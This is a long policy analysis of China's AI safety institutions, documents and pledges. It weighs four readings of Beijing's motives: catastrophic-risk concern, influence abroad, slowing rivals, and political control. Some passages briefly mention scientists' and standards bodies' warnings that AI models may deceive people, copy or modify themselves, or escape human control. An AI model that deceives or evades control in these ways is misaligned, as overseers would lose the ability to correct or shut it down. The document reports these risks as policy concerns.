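# Is China's AI Safety Effort Sincere? Competing Readings of Its Bodies, Documents and Pledges

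## China's AI safety bodies, documents and pledges, and four ways to read them

Chinese officials, companies and scientists have responded to the dangers of artificial intelligence, mostly since 2023, with expert bodies, risk frameworks, company pledges and diplomatic proposals. President Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control. Seventeen Chinese companies have promised rigorous safety testing, and a group of Chinese institutes has formed a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023 to test advanced models. Most analysts accept these facts but disagree about the motive behind the effort.

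Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reported "mounting evidence" that China shares leading Western scientists' fears of extreme risks. But Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, could not tell whether Beijing's first diplomatic steps came from genuine concern or were "simply geopolitical maneuvering". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary on the new Chinese safety institute, raises the same doubt about whether the institute signaled a serious national commitment or was "mostly talk". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, accepted that year that Beijing cares about something it calls AI safety, but argued that Western observers had misunderstood what Beijing means by the term.

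### The record since 2023

The moves came in bursts. Two diplomatic texts appeared in late 2023. The company pledges and the safety institute followed in the winter of 2024–25, within two months of each other, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #19*. Concordia is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and works with a state-backed laboratory. Within two weeks in September 2026, a national standards committee released the third edition of its risk framework, and Xi and President Donald Trump agreed on regular AI talks. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced the framework in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) and the talks in *Urgent* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already led a first round that month, and the two governments set the next for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report.

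| Date | Move | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi set out China's principles for international AI governance | Sheehan |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | China joined 28 other parties at a British summit in a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI | Sheehan |
| 24 December 2024 | AIIA commitments | 17 companies made voluntary safety pledges through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) | Concordia AI |
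| February 2025 | CnAISDA | Chinese institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris | AI Frontiers |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The government published a plan for international cooperation and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with a provisional seat in Shanghai | China Media Project; AI Frontiers |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 framework 3.0 | The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, revised its guidance on AI risks | Xinhua |
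| September 2026 | US–China AI dialogue | The two governments held a first round and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents | UDN; Xinhua |

Most of these acts require little of Beijing, which is one reason the argument about its motives has lasted. The Bletchley Declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, the company pledges have no enforcement mechanism, and the TC260 framework is guidance, not law. China does have binding AI rules, but the earliest, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, dealt with online content.

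### Who acts for "China"

The Communist Party's leadership has final authority: Xi, the Politburo of two dozen senior officials, and its seven-member Standing Committee. At the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, the leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". At a Politburo study session in February 2025, Xi made AI safety part of the country's national security framework.

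Several state bodies below the leadership share the work and compete for it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, wrote those first content rules and guided the drafting of the TC260 framework. Developers must file a model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it. The Ministry of State Security, which runs intelligence and counter-intelligence, watches for hostile foreign uses of AI and for leaks of secrets. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees technical standards for industry, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, works closely with the alliance that gathered the company pledges. The Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee wrote human control of AI into a set of ethical norms two years before the ministry sent its vice minister to Bletchley.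 Beijing has used its trade negotiators for the talks with Washington.

The actors outside the ministries include state-backed laboratories, chiefly the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI. A few scientists are also influential in their own right. The best known is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

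These actors need not share the same motives. In October 2023 Yao signed a paper with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". In 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, listed six AI risks in an official magazine, as summarised in HK01's Hong Kong news report *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He began with hostile forces that use deepfakes and AI-written text to spread political rumours, followed by automated cyberattacks, leaks of secret data, foreign technological monopolies, strain on the system of social governance, and the transformation of warfare. His list does not include an AI system escaping human control, and we can infer almost nothing about his fears from Yao's.

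Scientists also disagree. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao argued that research should urgently shift toward safety, while Gao Wen, a laboratory director who has lectured the Politburo on AI, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility. Companies' motives are even harder to judge. A firm may sign a safety pledge because its engineers are worried, because foreign customers expect it, or because an industry body close to a ministry asked it to.

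Institutional rivalry adds motives that have little to do with risk. Sheehan described several parts of the state as competing for leadership on AI governance, and CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, was formed as a coalition of existing institutes. According to AI Frontiers, a coalition spared the government from choosing a winner among them. If so, its structure partly reflects a wish to avoid conflict within the bureaucracy.

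The actors do influence one another, however. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan judged that senior scientists in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, whom technology executives tend to drown out. Scientists' fears can therefore reach China's top leaders, but showing that they have requires separate evidence about those leaders.

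### Anquan and the vocabulary of risk

All these documents use the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually suggests accidents and extreme dangers, while security suggests adversaries. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a model that deceives its makers, a model that hackers can break into, or a chatbot that discusses a forbidden subject. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

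Sometimes the context makes the meaning of "safety" clear. The plenum's call for AI oversight appears in a passage on public safety, next to food, drugs, biosafety and disaster relief, while AI-generated content comes up briefly in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that Party leaders meant large-scale threats to the public there, not censorship. The stock official phrase that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" is much less clear. Leaders used it for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used it again in September 2026 when reporters asked about American warnings of human extinction, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

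How one reads the company pledges of December 2024 can depend on the meaning of *anquan*, which appears in their Chinese title. Several Western analysts took the pledges as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on catastrophic dangers. Colville, at the China Media Project, compared them with a set of standards on AI *anquan* that the CAC released three months later. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards, so he uses them to interpret the pledges. His warning is fair, but the overlap doesn't prove that the pledges have the same focus. The signatories also promised dedicated safety teams and research on the most advanced systems, which a firm would hardly need just to stop a chatbot from discussing Taiwan.

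Some documents contain every sense at once. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the third TC260 framework covers the catastrophic dangers that American legislators discuss, and adds ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and supply cut-offs from foreign export controls. A translator who writes "safety" throughout such a text makes its drafters sound like Western safety researchers, while one who writes "security" throughout makes them sound like censors and spies.

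Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass harm. The harm could come through misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves its own design, or builds better successors, and each gain makes the next one easier. Analysts of China's position care about the term because Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese scientist, took it up early. In 2021, he and his co-authors argued that such a process could end in an "intelligence explosion" far beyond human ability, and that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

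An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Once others have copies, the developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing safeguards, which makes open release a safety problem. Open release also benefits countries that cannot afford to build such models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi urged other governments in July 2026 to seize the opportunities of open-source AI. Open release therefore bears on two quite different accounts of what Beijing wants.

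### The four readings

On the concern reading, China's AI safety moves come mainly from fear of catastrophic risk. Chinese scientists recognised the danger, and their warnings reached officials, who have begun to act.

The influence reading is that China makes these moves mainly to win standing, partners and rule-making power abroad. Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international governance, and AI safety gives them both a way to take part in it and an issue to lead on.

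The slow-rivals reading is that Beijing wants to restrain American developers while China catches up. A country that is behind gains from any limit that restricts the leading country more, so it has reason to stress the dangers of AI whether or not it believes in them.

According to the political-control reading, the worry is sincere but mainly about social order and Party rule. If so, the rules the CAC enforces on chatbots show what officials mean by *anquan* better than anything they sign at a summit.

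All four readings can be true at once. In his answer to those questions about extinction, Guo called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and also backed the United Nations for the main role in governing it. A government can fear an accident and also prefer to discuss it in a forum with many friendly governments. Signing at Bletchley kept China in the talks, whatever its leaders thought of the risks in the text. Chen's list includes a fear of subversion, a complaint about American technology controls, and alarm at what new American models can do in a cyberattack.

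Asking which motive dominates, in whom and over which risks, is therefore more useful than seeking a yes-or-no verdict on China's sincerity. The Ministry of State Security could be sincere about preventing cyberattacks but indifferent to the risk of losing control of AI. A laboratory in Shanghai could be sincere about both and have no say over how fast Chinese companies build AI.

### Why the answer matters

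A rival government has to decide whether to offer China restraint, talks or neither. Suppose Washington considers slowing its own developers if Beijing will do the same. If Party leaders fear losing control of frontier systems, they have their own reason to keep the agreement. If they mainly want to hold America back, the offer gives Chinese developers time, and only strict verification could make it safe. If they worry mainly about political order, they can address that by filtering what chatbots produce, so they have little reason to slow down, though they might still want talks about weapons or cyberattacks that threaten both countries. If they want prestige, they will come to almost any meeting, so their attendance is little evidence of sincerity.

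Rivals can hold talks without trusting each other. Sheehan cites the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, reasoning that it was better off if its enemy had some safety devices too. But he says any such exchange first requires both sides to recognise a common threat, and the four readings disagree about whether Chinese leaders recognise one.

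All three courses had American advocates in late 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that progress in AI "should be slower". Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen chaired by Xi, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". His Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that week. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

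## The case that China fears catastrophic AI risk

Sheehan wrote in 2024 that a few of China's most prominent computer scientists began discussing extreme AI risks in public around 2020. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the subject into the mainstream, and by mid-2024 it was gaining "some traction" in the country's top policy circles. Sheehan argued that views were changing quickly, from the technical elite upward, and that safety work would probably grow alongside the drive to catch up with the United States. He did not claim that the leadership had adopted the scientists' fears.

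A month later, Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that Party officials had begun over the previous year to use "AI safety" in a sense closer to Western usage. He said the Politburo had also taken a more direct interest in AI governance, which it had once left to the internet regulator. Sheehan attributed this interest to leaders now seeing AI as a matter of national power and geopolitical position. The Politburo's interest is therefore weak evidence that China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk.

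Sheehan's later writing is more cautious about China's motives. In a history of Chinese AI policy published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he and his co-author concluded that frontier safety "appears to be a rising concern", but described progress before 2025 as slow and mostly confined to scientific experts. By July 2026, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) no longer relied on sincerity at all. He expects each government to reduce AI risks where its own national security requires it, whatever the other does. In his view, the Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously", but can usually tell in a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought hard about it. He would walk away from any talks in which China offered safety work in exchange for looser controls on chips.

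This position is easier to defend than the one he took in 2024, because experts can observe whether officials understand a danger but can't directly observe their motives. It also claims less, since officials may understand a risk well and still decide to take it.

### The MIRI memo

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has warned for years that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Its three-page memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. MIRI concludes that Beijing has been open to talks on global AI governance since at least 2017.

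A willingness to engage fits all four readings, so the memo supports the concern reading only where a speaker describes a danger. Several entries don't describe one. In the July 2025 entry, Premier Li Qiang calls for a global governance framework with broad consensus. For the 2017 date, MIRI cites China's national AI development plan, which the Carnegie Endowment history describes as beginning a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation, with the aim of global leadership by 2030.

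The memo also has two factual slips, neither of which affects its argument. MIRI dates the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) place the launch in Paris that February in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which MIRI cites. MIRI also counts thirty countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, while Sheehan counts 29 parties, including the European Union.

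Double counting is a bigger problem, because three analysts reached similar views from the same sentence of Party text. The boldest claim came from *The Economist*, which judged in 2024 that Xi had sent his clearest signal yet of taking "the doomers' concerns seriously". The magazine based that judgment on the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight, the same clause Sheehan had analysed. Ng also relied on this clause in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*.

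The Party issued study materials to explain the plenum's decision, and Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee were among the editors. The materials call for forward-looking prevention to minimise AI risks, and refer favourably to the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. Ng, who works at Concordia AI, called this one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders are concerned. Study materials are mainly for officials at home, so a wish to impress foreigners explains them less well than it explains a speech at the United Nations.

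### From worried scientists to official texts

Singer and his co-authors drew on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Like Sheehan, they say that scientists became worried and used their standing to reach officials, and that the scientists' language then appeared in official texts.

The evidence for the first step is good. Andrew Yao began to mention safety in public talks around 2020 and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said humanity had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than itself, and added, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In June 2025, according to MIRI, he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

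Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, has been just as blunt. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence may see humans "as humans see ants". He also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, but that is weaker evidence of fear because American laboratories were ahead and a pause would have restrained them most.

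Xue Lan studies technology policy at Tsinghua University, where Yao also works. Xue's public language is drier than Yao's, and most of it comes from joint texts. The two men co-wrote the October 2023 paper that warned of human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue also led the drafting of a 2024 report that urged governments to fund safety research as a global public good.

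Much of this took place through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Yao is one of the main conveners. At the first meeting, in October 2023, he and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists signed a statement on reducing frontier risks. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines for AI development. Xue signed two of the first three statements. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the safety commitments that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul. The timing suggests that the dialogues influenced at least one company, although Zhipu may have had commercial reasons to join.

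The second step is access, which differs among the three men. Xue has the best-documented route into government. He chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance, and Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng sits on a similar national committee, directs a safety institute that serves the city of Beijing, and has served on a UN advisory body. None of these positions shows that either man has contact with the top leadership.

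Yao has the most prestige, and in 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work and congratulating him on twenty years of working in China. The letter is evidence that Xi respects Yao, but not that he accepts Yao's warnings. When Colville asked what senior leaders understood about AI, Sheehan answered, "we don't really know." Sheehan had not seen Yao's name among those who had lectured the Politburo, though he would not have been surprised to find it there, and he said that Yao's influence at that level had to be inferred.

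One scientist, Gao Wen, lectured the Politburo on AI at a study session in 2018, three years before he and his co-authors published their paper on catastrophic risk. He may have raised such risks then, but the later paper can't show that he did.

The best evidence for the third step is a phrase from September 2021, when the committee that Xue chaired called on developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand almost word for word two years later, and he has kept to it. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as saying in Washington in September 2026 that AI "must be kept under human control". The committee used the phrase before ChatGPT existed and two years before the Bletchley summit, so Chinese officials did not invent it to win a seat there. It also predates the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues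 cannot have been its source.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Xi called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and his co-authors saw this as a sign that the scientists behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

Safety language has appeared unevenly at lower levels. According to Ng, the standards committee TC260 told developers in a February 2024 technical document to watch for models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help to make biological and chemical weapons. Three months later, the first draft of a national standard based on that document omitted these long-term risks. The committee covered them at length again that September, in the first edition of its risk framework.

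### What Zhang Jun and Ding Xuexiang said

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, and a Chinese scientist and a Chinese diplomat spoke. The scientist, Zeng, briefed the Council as an expert and said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said, "We haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind."

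Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, was more measured. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) said that the effects of AI "may exceed human cognitive boundaries" and that governments had to keep the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He wanted warning systems, testing throughout a system's life, and a guarantee that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". This is recognisably the vocabulary of AI safety. The passages MIRI chose are presumably his most alarming, but they do not mention extinction.

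MIRI's extracts also leave out the rest of Zhang's message. In the same speech, China Daily (2023) reported, he urged countries to oppose "exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection". He accused "a certain developed country" of putting up barriers against others, according to South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'*, and demanded equal access to technology. The summary of South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'* highlighted his support for the UN as the central forum for AI rules. The stop-button remark alone suggests a worried government, but Zhang also used the speech to complain about American technology policy and seek a friendlier venue.

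Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remarks at Davos in January 2025 carry more weight because he belongs to the Standing Committee. Answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, Ding compared AI to driving on a motorway and said that without control of the brakes, "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (translation from China Daily, 2025). He said unmanaged competition between countries would become a "grey rhino", the Chinese policy term for a large and visible danger that people ignore. He hoped that shared rules would make AI an Ali Baba's treasure cave and not a Pandora's box.

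How alarmed Ding sounds depends on the translation. In MIRI's version, which cites a video of the session, he warned against "reckless competition". The official English summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025) says "disorderly competition", and the newsletter Geopolitechs says "uncontrolled". "Reckless" implies that developers are endangering everyone, while "disorderly" implies that there are no agreed rules. Ding wanted the UN to have the central role in writing those rules, as it has done for nuclear safety and biosecurity.

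Ding's comparison with brakes is also only a limited warning, because it presents safety as what allows a country to go faster. He told the audience that China had robust regulatory systems and was confident it could manage the technology well. He attributed the danger to competition among nations and did not suggest that Chinese developers should slow down.

### Does the scientists' fear belong to the state?

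There is strong evidence that Yao, Zeng and Xue fear catastrophic AI risk, but little evidence that they persuaded China's leaders. They have stated their concern repeatedly over several years, to Chinese as well as foreign audiences, and it is hard to see what they would gain by inventing it. Official texts now contain their vocabulary, but nobody has shown how it got there. Sheehan noticed that Xi's initiative echoed the 2021 norms, but he does not identify who carried the phrase from a ministry committee to the leadership, or why the leaders wanted it. The leaders might have accepted the scientists' reasoning, or they might equally have liked a phrase that suited foreign audiences, required nothing specific, and resembled the "controllable" technology they had been demanding for years.

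A scientist's sincerity also doesn't prove that the state promoting him is sincere. Even a government with no fear of runaway AI would have reason to send Yao and Zeng to international meetings, because their foreign colleagues trust them. Singer and his co-authors largely agree. They believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely concerned, but that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They describe the experts as a minority in a policy community that remains focused on development.

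The Geneva talks of May 2024 support this doubt to some extent. According to the Carnegie Endowment history, Washington sent some of its most technical AI officials to discuss safety, while Beijing sent a delegation dominated by foreign affairs officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled. A leadership afraid of losing control might have sent people who could discuss the problem. But the Foreign Ministry may simply have kept the talks for itself. In ChinaFile's June 2026 discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor acknowledged both Geneva and the critics who accuse Beijing of a long history of dissembling in security talks, but argued that China had since become more attentive to AI risks as the technology advanced.

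Chan (2026) objects more directly in *China is scared of AI* that China's political leaders and the founders of its AI companies do not warn of human extinction as some of their American counterparts have, and that the idea is not central to Chinese policy. He attributes this partly to Chinese companies having less computing power, which leads them to expect rapid AI self-improvement to be far off. Policymakers seem to agree, he writes. Chan does see "some, limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, starting with cybersecurity.

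Chan's objection works best against the claim that Chinese leaders fear losing control of a superhuman system, because they have been silent about extinction. His own evidence gives some support to the claim that they fear mass harm from AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But even that fear need not lead to restraint. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. A column in Jewish World Review similarly argues that Beijing needs no convincing about the risks, only reassurance that AI safety "is not another name for holding China back".

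### The Party's own reason to be afraid

Those who hold the concern reading can answer that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear AI, whatever scientists tell them. The Party wants to control information, companies and organised groups, and an AI system that nobody can control would threaten that. Sheehan's 2026 argument depends on this self-interest, and Singer and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to Chinese models in particular. China's internet controls keep most foreign AI products away from ordinary citizens, so a dangerous system from a Chinese laboratory might worry the leadership more than an American one.

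If this is right, the political-control reading supports the concern reading instead of competing with it. The existing rules could also serve both political control and the reduction of catastrophic risk. Before registering their models with the government, developers must already assess them, mainly for risks to social stability and data security. Ng pointed out that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could add a test for that risk to the same assessment.

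The public record of the security services supports only part of the argument. An article by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, in effect warns that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'*. But his main worry was AI in an enemy's hands, and he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as sources of new cyber risk. A government can fear this without believing that AI might escape everyone's control.

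A habit of control may even make leaders less afraid. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report by Lily Kuo of *The New York Times*, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue system by cutting its power, shutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. Officials who believe they could do this have little reason to fear the scenario that frightens Yao, and Ding's confidence at Davos suggests a similar lack of fear.

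The reply shows that the Party would have a strong motive to act if its leaders thought loss of control was likely, but not that they think so. The leaders' confidence could prove misplaced, since a blackout in China would not affect copies of a Chinese open-weight model already running abroad. Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI incident could quickly shift official attention from promoting innovation to managing risk.

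## The case that China uses AI safety to gain influence abroad

Chinese officials who are confident they can manage AI at home may still find it useful to discuss its dangers with other countries. The best evidence for the view that China uses AI safety to gain influence is what it has offered other governments: Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, and WAICO, an international organisation whose founding agreement had 38 signatory countries by November 2026.

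### From Xi's initiative to a 13-point plan

Xi announced the initiative at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global investment and infrastructure programme. Colville, writing for the China Media Project in late 2025, saw clear symbolism in the setting. But the text's opening paragraphs also warn of risks that are hard to foresee, say that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity, and call for equal weight on development and *anquan*. In November 2025 China (2025) submitted the initiative to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. So the same text has served to reassure people who worry about AI and to court governments that want more of it.

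Premier Li Qiang presented China's Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released America's AI Action Plan. He offered the world "more Chinese solutions", according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) linked the plan to China's ambition to shape global governance as technological competition intensified. The contrast with Washington suited Beijing. Basu's Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) observes that the American plan offered little on diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

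The timing alone is weak evidence of a motive, because the Shanghai conference meets every July and officials could hardly have drafted 13 points in three days. The contents are more useful, and the table groups the points by main subject.

| Main subject | Points | What the drafters call for |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and adoption | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Faster innovation, fewer technology barriers, AI in industry and public services |
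| Infrastructure, data and energy | 4, 6, 7 | Data centres, computing power, shared data sets, low-power chips |
| Open source | 5 | Cross-border developer communities and open sharing of technical resources |
| Standards and forums | 8, 11, 13 | Work through standards bodies and the UN, and exchanges among companies and think tanks |
| Capacity building | 12 | Joint laboratories, training and infrastructure for developing countries |
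| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response, data protection |

Only one of the 13 points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mainly about safety, and none is about catastrophic risk. The plan does not mention biological weapons, models that deceive people, or systems escaping human control. The closest it comes is a preamble on "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a general wish for AI to be controllable. Three points mention developing countries, in connection with infrastructure, the UN and capacity building.

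An official worried about extreme dangers could still have written point 10. Its testing, sharing of information about threats and emergency planning would all help against such dangers, and it also calls for more research into making AI systems interpretable. Safety also comes up briefly elsewhere, for instance in a call for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. But China's standards committee had covered extreme risks at length ten months earlier, in the first edition of the TC260 framework. The government had that language available and left it out of its main offer to other countries.

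### WAICO from proposal to first summit

Beijing proposed WAICO on the day it published the Action Plan, but gave few details of how it would work. Xi promoted the idea in November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. At a June 2026 press conference for a white paper on "more just and equitable" global governance, officials said they were speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the project as a response to the developing countries of the Global South, which want to close the gap in digital technology.

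Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony attended by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month. The Business Times' opinion article *Waico* pointed out that none of the original 29 belongs to the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies.

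The agreement establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) adds that WAICO will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies and use AI in industry and medicine.

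The RCC lists promoting safe AI as an objective, but neither account gives WAICO the job of testing advanced models, investigating accidents or setting limits on what members may build. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian delegates proposed the department at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, which suggests that WAICO did not yet have one. Another Iranian official at the summit asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models.

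The known resources are modest. In his speech on 17 July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training over five years. If China divided them among the other 37 signatories alone, each would get about 27 a year. He also offered cooperation centres to regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. Xinhua's reports on the launch give no budget or membership fees.

China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and that this showed its "sincere willingness", according to the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (2026). *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, repeated the claim and stressed that China had acted within four months. Russia's prime minister then signed a decree accepting the agreement, Vesti.ru (2026) reported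 on 18 November. The decree took effect on 26 November.

By the end of November 2026, WAICO had a founding treaty, 38 signatories and a host city, and had held its first summit. But Guo said that month that China was still working to turn it into a functioning organisation. Ratification is good evidence that Beijing wants WAICO to exist, which nobody disputes, but a government that wanted only influence would have ratified just as quickly.

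### Why analysts see a bid for influence

In an essay published two months before the signing, Basu argues that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and now also wants to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The group that introduced it, co-chaired by China and Zambia, includes 80 countries and UN bodies and runs AI seminars for its members. China has opened an AI centre in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies and has another with Laos.

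Basu expected China to use WAICO to reach agreement among friendly governments first, then coordinate their positions at the UN. This could make WAICO worth founding even though it has no power over its members, since 38 governments make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. He also thinks the United States has left room for this. The Trump administration has withdrawn from several bodies that dealt with digital rights and cyber training, and at the New Delhi AI summit in early 2026 its delegation promoted American "dominance" of AI.

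The essay is persuasive about China's methods but less so about its motives. Basu assumes that Beijing wants to spread authoritarian norms, relying largely on its record on internet governance, and barely discusses whether Chinese leaders fear AI. His claim that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed is also out of date, since many have now signed up to WAICO. His broader prediction that they will take what is useful from China without adopting its whole outlook could still prove right, because signing a loose agreement commits them to very little.

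Colville's evidence comes partly from texts written for readers inside China, in which officials have less reason to say what foreigners want to hear. China's 2017 national AI plan named a stronger international position as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. At a 2018 Politburo study session on AI, Xi called the technology a "strategic lever" and spoke of a "lead goose effect", in which the lead bird sets the flock's course.

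Both texts are about AI itself rather than its safety, however, and a government can want AI for prestige and still worry sincerely about its risks. The influence reading needs evidence that Beijing uses safety in particular to raise its standing. Colville found some in an expert commentary that accompanied the 2025 edition of the TC260 framework. Its author wrote that the framework would win international trust, "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". Colville also cites an opinion article in *Nature* that praised China's regulation of AI and urged other governments to support WAICO. If Beijing hoped that a reputation for safety would attract support for its institutions, the article is an example of that happening.

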